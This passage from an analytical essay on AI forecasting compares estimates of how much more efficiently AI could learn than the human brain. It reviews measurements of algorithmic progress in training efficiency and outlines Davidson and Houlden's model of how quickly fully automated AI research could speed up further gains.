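| Genes that fall short of the best human combination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
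| A learning algorithm found by blind search | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination through language | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven | 7,000 to 9 × 10^13 times | 4 to 14 |

The totals differ by 10 orders of magnitude. The first row accounts for 4 of them and is based on the most detailed calculation.

### A network too large for its data

DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that language models use compute most efficiently when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each second of life as one data point. Thirty years then provide 10^9 data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses. A person would have to live about 63 million years to reach 20 data points per synapse.

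If the same law applied to brains, a much smaller network with somewhat more data could perform as well for far less compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal network needs about 8.5 times as much data as an infinitely large one with the same loss. With so many synapses per data point, the brain is close to infinitely large for this purpose, so its compute-optimal equivalent would need:

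data = 8.5 × 10^9 data points

parameters = 8.5 × 10^9 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.3 × 10^8

training compute = 6 × 4.3 × 10^8 × 8.5 × 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 46,000 times less than 10^24 FLOP, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu wrote code to do the calculation properly for the paper and got 4.5. The smaller network would need eight or nine lifetimes of experience. No animal can have that much, but a developer could collect it from many sources at once.

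Taken literally, the result can't be right. OpenAI trained its 2019 language model, GPT-2, with nearly 90 times as much compute, and it was nowhere near as capable as an adult. The brain must therefore get much more out of its synapses and experience than the formula allows, so it doesn't follow the curve DeepMind fitted to language models. The calculation can still serve as an analogy if a shortage of data hurts the brain's performance about as much as it hurts a language model's, but nobody has measured this. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's best ratio of data to synapses might be completely different, and their range goes down to a gain of only 10. They still find it very plausible that the brain is undertrained, because animals don't live long enough to learn more.

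The answer also depends on what counts as a data point. Patel estimated that a person experiences tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is much more than one per second. The next table keeps the brain's computation at 10^24 FLOP and varies only the amount of data.

| Data points in thirty years | Compute for an equally good smaller network | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 (one a second) | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 46,000 times |
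| 10^10 (ten a second) | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 460 times |
| 10^11 (a hundred a second) | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 times |

With ten times as much data, the saving is a hundred times smaller, because the equivalent network then needs ten times the data and ten times the parameters. At a hundred data points a second, the gain falls below Davidson and Houlden's range.

The brain's size may also be useful in itself. If Gwern is right that people generalise so well because their brains are vastly oversized, a small network trained on more data would generalise less well than a large one, even if it predicted its training data equally well.

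### Better lessons

Someone who becomes an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and probably much less, because they also spend time on subjects like history and poetry. An AI could study twenty-four hours a day, which gives the threefold gain at the low end. The tenfold gain assumes a person who studies for 2.4 hours a day.

Leaving out subjects such as history and poetry is a real gain only for a developer who wants a specialist. An adult's general competence includes those subjects, so omitting them makes the target easier without making learning more efficient. Some of what a person learns in apparently irrelevant hours probably helps too. The players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment finished an unfamiliar game quickly because they already knew about ladders and keys from outside the game.

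The learning material could also improve. People learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who has worked hard on a lesson, and Davidson and Houlden expect AI systems to prepare even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman performance. They think this would improve learning by a factor of at least 3 and plausibly 300.

There is good evidence that better training material saves compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Superhuman demonstrations likewise have to come from a system that is already superhuman, so they can reduce the compute needed to train a second such system but not the first.

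### A better learner

The fourth row of the list covers three physical constraints. Signals travel slowly through the brain, which rules out algorithms that need distant parts to exchange results quickly. The brain also can't share weights. An image-recognition program can learn to detect an edge once and apply the same weights at every point in the picture, but a synapse exists in only one place, so the brain has to learn a separate edge detector for each part of the visual field. The third constraint is that a synapse changes in response to nearby activity, whereas standard AI training adjusts every weight in the network according to how it contributed to an error.

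Computers have constraints of their own, such as the time and energy it takes to fetch weights from memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and its learning algorithm together, while AI researchers would have to fit new algorithms to chips that already exist. Davidson and Houlden say it is hard to know how much these differences matter, and suggest a factor of 3 to 100.

The fifth row is based on differences between people. Combining all the best human gene variants, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation assumes that doubling lifetime computation is equivalent to adding about 30 points, so adding 100 points would be equivalent to multiplying computation by 2^(100/30), or about 10. But IQ scores rank people against each other, and 100 points above average is more than six standard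 deviations, far outside the range in which anyone could have checked how much computation a point corresponds to. The differences between people do show that an average brain is not at the limit.

The sixth row covers fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm. Evolution searches blindly and sometimes gets stuck with a bad design. One nerve in the giraffe, for example, runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. AI systems could write learning algorithms far more complicated than anything that fits in a genome, and could even write some knowledge directly into the program. Davidson and Houlden estimate the gain at 3 to 30 times. Cannell would put it much lower, because he believes evolution already found a learning method that is hard to beat.

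The last row concerns teams. People have to explain their ideas in words, but copies of an AI could exchange their internal activity directly. This might make a large group several times as effective, but it wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train the first member.

### Cutting 14 to 10

The upper ends of the seven ranges multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden use only 10, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. For example, a carefully prepared curriculum would already leave out irrelevant material, so the second and third rows partly describe the same change. The best human genes presumably build a better learning algorithm, which the sixth row also describes. And a network that already has plenty of data has less to gain from making each example more informative.

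The size of the reduction for overlap is a judgement, and it used to be smaller. The published paper first gave the upper total as 12 orders of magnitude. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the paper, added up the ranges and got 14. Davidson corrected the total but left the final figure at 10, so the reduction grew from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 without any new finding about how much the items overlap.

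Finnveden also doubted that 14 was too high, since the list is supposed to describe the limit of what any technology could achieve, and we have little experience of such limits. He mentioned that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that he had picked a favorable example. Davidson replied that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, so they were easier to improve at first. He then estimated that computers could become about 6 OOMs more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching the Landauer limit. That is somewhere in the middle of his range, but it applies to energy and not to learning. He accepted that raising the top of the range from 10 to 16 would be reasonable, though 16 seemed too high to him.

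Another commenter objected to the individual guesses, asking why better data could give a 300-fold gain but not a 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold one. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer, and the commenter worried that a long paper with a formal model would make these guesses look like evidence. Davidson explained that he had asked various people how learning could improve beyond the brain and how large each gain might be, and had then asked others to review the results. He conceded that the range for fundamental improvements was especially ungrounded. He had added it after a reviewer pointed out that there might be improvements nobody had listed. He said he had probably understated the uncertainty, but that even rough guesses carry some information, because he would have expected less improvement if the people he asked had suggested no large gains.

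Davidson's defence is partly right, because the interviews produced several plausible ways to improve on the brain and it would be surprising if none of them worked. But a range of 3 to 30 for all the improvements no one has thought of yet can't be an upper limit, and the paper now says some of the gains could exceed its figures.

Forethought's February 2025 note gives a higher total than the August paper. Starting from GPT-6, it estimates 5 OOMs to reach human efficiency and another 4 to 12 beyond it, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. The August paper estimates 2 to 6 OOMs and then 4 to 10, for a total of 6 to 16 and a midpoint of 11. The similarity of the two estimates doesn't strengthen the case, because the February note took its range of 4 to 12 from Davidson's work on the August paper.

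### More capability or less compute

Gains in training efficiency can be upward, giving developers more capability for the same compute, or downward, giving them the same capability for less compute. Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs are upward gains. With 4 OOMs, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what a brain-like learner could achieve only with 10^28 FLOP. It doesn't follow that anyone could train a human-level system with 10^20 FLOP.

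The upward and downward gains are equal only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. Suppose instead that a run of 10^22 FLOP with the new method performs as well as an old run with 100 times as much compute, and a run of 10^24 FLOP performs as well as an old run with 1,000 times as much. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP then gets performance that used to take 10^27, an upward gain of 3 OOMs. But a developer who wants only the performance that used to take 10^24 FLOP needs 10^22, a downward gain of 2 OOMs.

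Some important methods have given larger gains in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold gain, though this goes far beyond the experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that accounting for this dependence on scale roughly halves the estimated rate of progress in small runs of 10^18 FLOP. If improvements beyond the brain also work best in large runs, they will raise what a large budget can achieve more than they reduce the requirement.

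An upward gain can be infinite. If the old method could never learn some skill, no amount of compute would let it match a new method that can. The new method might still save very little compute on the skills both can learn.

Not all gains from better algorithms go into intelligence. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that developers can use better algorithms to run more copies of a system, make it faster or make it smarter. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that a millionfold gain might allow a thousand times as many copies, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

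The distinction also weakens a comparison with history. One reason Davidson and Houlden give for doubting their own figures is that the largest well-supported gain they knew of was about 2 OOMs in three years, for models as capable as GPT-2. Finnveden pointed out that this was a downward gain, which is weak evidence about upward ones, and Davidson agreed. Davidson suggested training the best possible model with GPT-2's compute and working out how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match it, but he knew of no data on this. Later measurements of downward progress are also higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, or 2.4 to 3.6 OOMs over two years.

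Davidson and Houlden don't estimate the limit on downward gains, but they expect it to be much closer than their 10 OOMs, since no one could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses to run for a single step. A downward gain of 10 OOMs would reduce training to 10^14 FLOP, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second.

Their list also mixes downward and upward gains. Besiroglu's 4.5 OOMs for the undertrained brain is downward, since he calculated how much less compute would give the same performance. The gain from better coordination is purely upward. The totals of 6 to 16 OOMs mix the two as well, because they measure the distance from present methods to the brain at a fixed level of ability and the distance beyond the brain at a fixed amount of compute.

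The requirement could fall below 10^24 FLOP only through changes that let a single system reach ordinary adult competence with less computation. A smaller network, better lessons and a better algorithm could all do this. The estimated gain from a smaller network depends on a scaling law that doesn't fit the brain, and the estimates for the other two rest mostly on guesses. The comparison between KataGo and a Go professional covers only Go, and nobody has a similar measurement for the whole range of things an adult can do.

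## How fast training has become more efficient

How soon developers could match the efficiency of human learning depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. Researchers measure that pace by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it as methods improve.

Estimates of recent gains in training efficiency range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. Noisy data explains some of this spread, but researchers also count different things as progress.

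### From image classifiers to benchmark scores

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used as their benchmark the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later designs and counted the FLOP each one used to match that score. The best design of 2019, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. This is equivalent to the required compute halving every 16 months, or efficiency growing about 1.7-fold a year. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half the arithmetic.

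This measurement depends on small choices, such as when AlexNet's developers stopped training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold gain.

Retraining a decade of language models would be very expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated efficiency gains statistically. They collected the sizes, amounts of training text and scores at predicting standard passages of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then adjusted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and token counted for more every year, treating better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more text. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a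 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the source of the common figure that training efficiency grows threefold a year.

The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They warn that their results aren't compelling evidence that a tiny model trained with every modern improvement could match a huge one. Their method can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, and it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make their estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

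Benchmarks pose another problem, because each one covers a narrow range of ability. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

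C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which contains models of several sizes trained by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

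e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A small error in k changes this result greatly. The estimate is fourfold a year from the Llama 2 family alone and 20-fold from the Llama 3.1 family, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold. The equation also assumes that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. Ho and colleagues adopted this assumption because they had too little data to test it.

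MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year includes training after pretraining and is based on the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute at the time. One commenter objected that the estimate depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used very large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next model to match them with less compute then appears to show a large gain in efficiency, although other developers may already have had its methods.

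Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers above, reviewed all these studies for Epoch AI and guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b provides a check on the lower part of that range. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

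### Why Cotra's forecast was late

Cotra assumed much slower algorithmic progress than this. Astral Codex Ten says she assumed about 30% a year, while the actual rate was about 200%, or threefold, and that this error is the main reason her forecast date was so late. The numbers come from John Crox, who compared her forecasts with Epoch AI data in 2025. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, measured in orders of magnitude, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

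Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured and deliberately lengthened it. She reasoned that large groups of researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark like AlexNet's, but nobody could yet do the same with a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other main component, and that some readers would think it more reasonable to shorten the halving time instead.

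When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, the model's predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. This correction accepts the threefold rate as given, but later work has raised doubts about what that rate measures.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Anson Ho's best guess is that training methods become ten times as efficient each year. He points out that, oddly, this would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, even though the two designs aren't very different.

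In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold estimate. They began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part of the model at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute training then took.

| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
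| Newer way of keeping the network's internal signals in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 times |
| Newer way of representing word order | 1.44 times |
| Newer function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedule for the size of learning steps | less than 1.05 times |

Multiplying such savings together exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they expected a 3.55-fold loss in efficiency but measured a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Testing it only in the modern car would overestimate how much engines had improved.

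The tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Adding published estimates for changes that couldn't be tested, such as better text, raised the total to about 76-fold. That still left a factor of about 290 to explain.

Scale was most of the explanation, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend lines for both designs to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and added the effect of correcting how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Before DeepMind's Chinchilla study in 2022, the standard advice led developers to build models that were too large for their training text. This mistake reduced efficiency only slightly in small runs but more in large ones.

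| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think the remaining 6.5-fold difference from the earlier estimate could come from better text, smaller innovations or errors in their own extrapolation.

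The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Developers can increase the transformer's advantage over the LSTM just by training larger models, without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same design, a transformer with mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

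These estimates are uncertain. The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two trend lines were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or almost 36,000-fold. The study also stops in 2023 and doesn't cover the reinforcement learning behind many later advances. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites newer work in which the gain is 7- to 20-fold and keeps increasing with scale.

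Scale can't explain all of the gains, either. Anson Ho notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP fits that observation. If compute stays the same, old inventions give a developer no extra benefit, so any improvement must come from something new. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the extra benefit that old inventions give at larger scale should contribute much less to the companies' internal figures than to a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012.

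### Better text or better algorithms

Part of the progress comes from training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Byrnes took up the argument the following February in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have produced less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows about threefold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes together, and twofold for techniques that Gundlach and colleagues left out. The total comes to about 30% a year.

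Cotra assumed the same rate. If Byrnes is right, her figure was reasonable for core algorithms but wrong for her purpose, because better training text also reduces the compute a developer needs.

Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

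| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

Only the algorithms and the text reduce the FLOP used in training. Together they give a 40-fold reduction in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, the same pace that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. The large factor for text is plausible, since GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from carefully selected educational pages. But Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, and didn't measure them separately.

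In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured the effect of text. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the newest text and recipe gave a gain of about 15-fold over the oldest pair, or 1.57-fold a year. That total is only a third of what the two separate gains would give if they multiplied.

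Their estimate is far below threefold a year, and they give several reasons why it may be too low for leading developers. Their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and they didn't test expert-written or AI-generated text. They also think the main benefit of model research was making huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A method that lets a run of 10^25 FLOP finish is valuable even if it saves no compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

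Byrnes invited corrections and got many. One commenter listed techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including Muon, a rule for adjusting weights that the commenter said gives a twofold gain by itself. Byrnes had first estimated the core gains at three- to fivefold, but raised his estimate to tenfold after the discussion. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their paper covers only the period up to the first half of 2023, and that they consider the later techniques important.

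The same commenter argued that a large difference in efficiency can arise without any obvious difference in data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, scored as well on a common-sense test as two families of open models from 2023 that used about ten times as much compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books. The oldest model also did best for the compute it used, which doesn't fit well with the idea that algorithms have steadily improved. Neither could rule out the other's explanation.

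Another reader thought Byrnes should have counted reinforcement learning as a gain in efficiency, because it enables a small model to match a larger one trained without it. Byrnes agreed that reinforcement learning matters, but said the threefold estimate he was criticising measured only how well models predict text. The reader's broader definition is more useful for a comparison with human learning, because that comparison depends on the total compute needed to produce an adult's abilities, by whatever kind of training.

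Some reported progress may be double counting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes describes a hypothetical company that runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys many more chips and falls to 40%, because the larger cluster spends more time passing data around, and its engineers then work their way back to 60%. That recovery could be called a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but adding it to an estimate that already counts all the new chips at 60% would count the same gain twice. Published figures suggest that such work mostly offsets the difficulties of larger clusters, since large training runs reached 46% of maximum speed in 2022 and around 40% in 2024.

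### Whether the gains reach a run of 10^24 FLOP

The argument from human learning depends on improvements that still save compute when a training run has shrunk to about 10^24 FLOP. The two big improvements in Gundlach's account meet that condition, since the transformer already had its large advantage at about 10^22 FLOP. But developers have already made both, so only new improvements can reduce the compute required any further, and these may save less as training runs shrink.

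Suppose a new method is no better than the old one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but saves a quarter of every order of magnitude above that. A capability that used to take 10^28 FLOP now takes 10^26. A second improvement of the same kind reduces this to 10^24.5, and a third to about 10^23.4. Someone who expected the second improvement to save two orders of magnitude, as the first did, would have predicted 10^24 after two improvements, but it takes a third to get that low.

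The historical effect may have been much larger. Forethought used the first version of Gundlach's paper, which had somewhat higher totals, to calculate a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 for developers whose training runs grew along with the industry's. For developers who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, and nearly all of it came from the transformer.

Savings from better training text might instead persist, or even grow, in smaller runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from almost anything. However, most of the collections they tested were selected from the same crawl of the web, and choosing better pages from a fixed stock can only save so much. Text from a stronger model could add to the supply, but that model would have to be trained first.

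### Years to close the gap

If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the time needed to close a gap is

years = gap in OOMs ÷ log₁₀(yearly factor)

The table applies this to three gaps. The gap is 2 OOMs if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP already equals a competent adult, 4 under Davidson and Houlden's assumption of 10^28 FLOP, and 5 under Forethought's assumption of 10^29.

| Pace of improvement | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 5 OOMs |
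|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3.5 years (Cotra's lifetime anchor) | 23 years | 47 years | 58 years |
| 30% a year (Byrnes's core algorithms) | 18 | 35 | 44 |
| 1.57-fold a year (Patel and Han's small runs) | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| 3-fold a year (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 6-fold a year (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The time needed to close the gap depends more on the assumed pace of progress than on the assumed size of the gap. Widening the gap from 2 OOMs to 5 multiplies the time by 2.5, while slowing the pace from sixfold a year to 30% a year multiplies it by nearly seven. The sixfold estimate is itself very uncertain. At the top of its range, 50-fold a year, developers would close a gap of 5 OOMs in three years, and at the bottom they would never close it.

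None of these extrapolations is reliable, and better statistics would fix only part of the problem. The faster rates come from a period when training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, so they include whatever developers gained by using the transformer at larger scales. A developer trying to do the same thing with less and less compute would be moving to smaller scales instead. The slower rates leave out reinforcement learning and other methods that have produced much of the recent progress.

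The measurements also cover only abilities that models already have. Researchers could track the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance over seven years because AlexNet already existed. No model yet matches an adult at everything, so no one can measure how the compute needed for human-level performance has fallen. Models may also improve faster on benchmarks than on the rest of what adults do, since developers can aim at a benchmark directly. This was one of Cotra's reasons for choosing a low rate of improvement. That rate led to a poor forecast of progress on language models, but it could still be right for the abilities that benchmarks miss.

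The pace has not been constant either. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, three of four measures of capability show strong evidence of a speed-up, which came from reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024, just before the first of these models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. A single change in method was enough to speed up progress, and it might speed up again if researchers can hand their experiments to AI systems.

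## Automated research and the speed of further gains

AI companies already give much of their research work to their own models, which write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments. This work leads to better models, which can then do more of it. According to the *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If AI took over those tasks as well, research effort would no longer depend on how many researchers a company could hire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. An AI workforce could double on existing chips as soon as someone halved the computation each copy needs.

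### A model of the feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden simulate this loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation starts when AI fully automates research at one company, whose supply of chips then stays constant. They measure software in workers, so software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Progress depends on cognitive work and on compute for experiments:

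research input = work^α × compute^(1−α)

growth rate of software ∝ research input^λ ÷ software^β

The exponent α, set to 0.5, is the importance of cognitive work relative to compute. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, so λ is less than 1 and is set to 0.6. Improvements also get harder to find as software gets better, and the exponent β, set to 0.25, determines how quickly this happens.

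Since AI does all the work, the amount of work grows in proportion to software. With constant compute, the growth rate is then proportional to software^(αλ−β). Davidson and Houlden combine the exponents into two parameters:

p = αλ = 0.3

r = αλ ÷ β = 1.2

The first, p, determines how much a sudden increase in the workforce helps. Doubling it makes progress 2^0.3 times as fast, a gain of only 23%. The second, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Together they determine how each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next:

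next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before, while an r below 1 makes each doubling take longer. Davidson and Houlden also lower r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero and progress stops at the ceiling they estimated by listing possible improvements on the brain.

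Full automation also speeds up progress initially. In their scenario, the AI researchers think 30 times as fast as people, which multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. There are also 30 times as many of them, which multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Together, these make progress 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates between 10 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, because less capable AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

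Their estimate of r starts from image classifiers, whose training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then adjust this estimate five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
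| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first adjustment assumes that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as two doublings of the workforce. This is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0 and 2.5 gives 1.5, so we can't tell from the available evidence whether the loop would speed up or merely keep its initial pace. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

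### One run at the median values

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up reduces the doubling time to 0.375 months, or about 11 days. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, software can double 36.5 times before reaching it, and r falls by about 0.033 with each doubling.

| Doublings completed | r | Time for the next doubling | Time elapsed |
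|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 10.4 days | 1.1 months |
| 6 | 1.00 | 10.0 days | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 0.87 | 10.5 days | 3.4 months |
| 13 | 0.77 | 11.8 days | 4.5 months |

After about six doublings, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. A gain of 4 orders of magnitude (13.3 doublings) takes 4.6 months, compared with 40 months at the recent pace.

The feedback loop has little effect on this result. If progress stayed at eight times the recent pace, 4 OOMs would take 5.0 months, so the loop saves less than two weeks. Progress peaks at only 14% above its starting pace. The initial speed-up matters far more, because the time is inversely proportional to it. With a speed-up of 2, the same gain takes 18 months, and with 32 it takes five weeks.

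A low r can still make the run much longer than forecast. With the other medians unchanged, an r of 3.6 shortens the run to 2.4 months, but an r of 0.4 lengthens it to about 13 years. The thirteenth doubling alone takes more than four of those years.

These 4 OOMs also differ from the 4-OOM gap in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden estimate between the first automated researchers and human learning. They assume that training efficiency doubles every six months and software every three, so one doubling of training efficiency counts as two of software. Closing the gap would then take 26.6 doublings of software, and the ceiling would be 73 doublings away instead of 36.5. Under the same rule, closing the gap would take 8.7 months, compared with 6.6 years at the recent pace. Some of that progress may go into making the AI more capable, so a company still might not be able to train a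 human-level system with 10^24 FLOP by then.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from hardware and software together, roughly 1 OOM of effective compute, so three years is about 3 OOMs. In a version where automation arrives gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%, partly because that version starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

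### Whether experiments would hold it back

Researchers need compute to run the experiments that show which ideas work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect this to cut short the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. They accept that a self-sustaining loop would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input. But if ideas and experiments are complements, a lack of compute would soon hold back even an AI company with unlimited ideas.

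Economists describe how well one input can replace another with this formula, in which 1 is today's amount of each input:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × work^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the second term approaches zero as the amount of work grows without limit. If compute stays at 1, the pace can therefore never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

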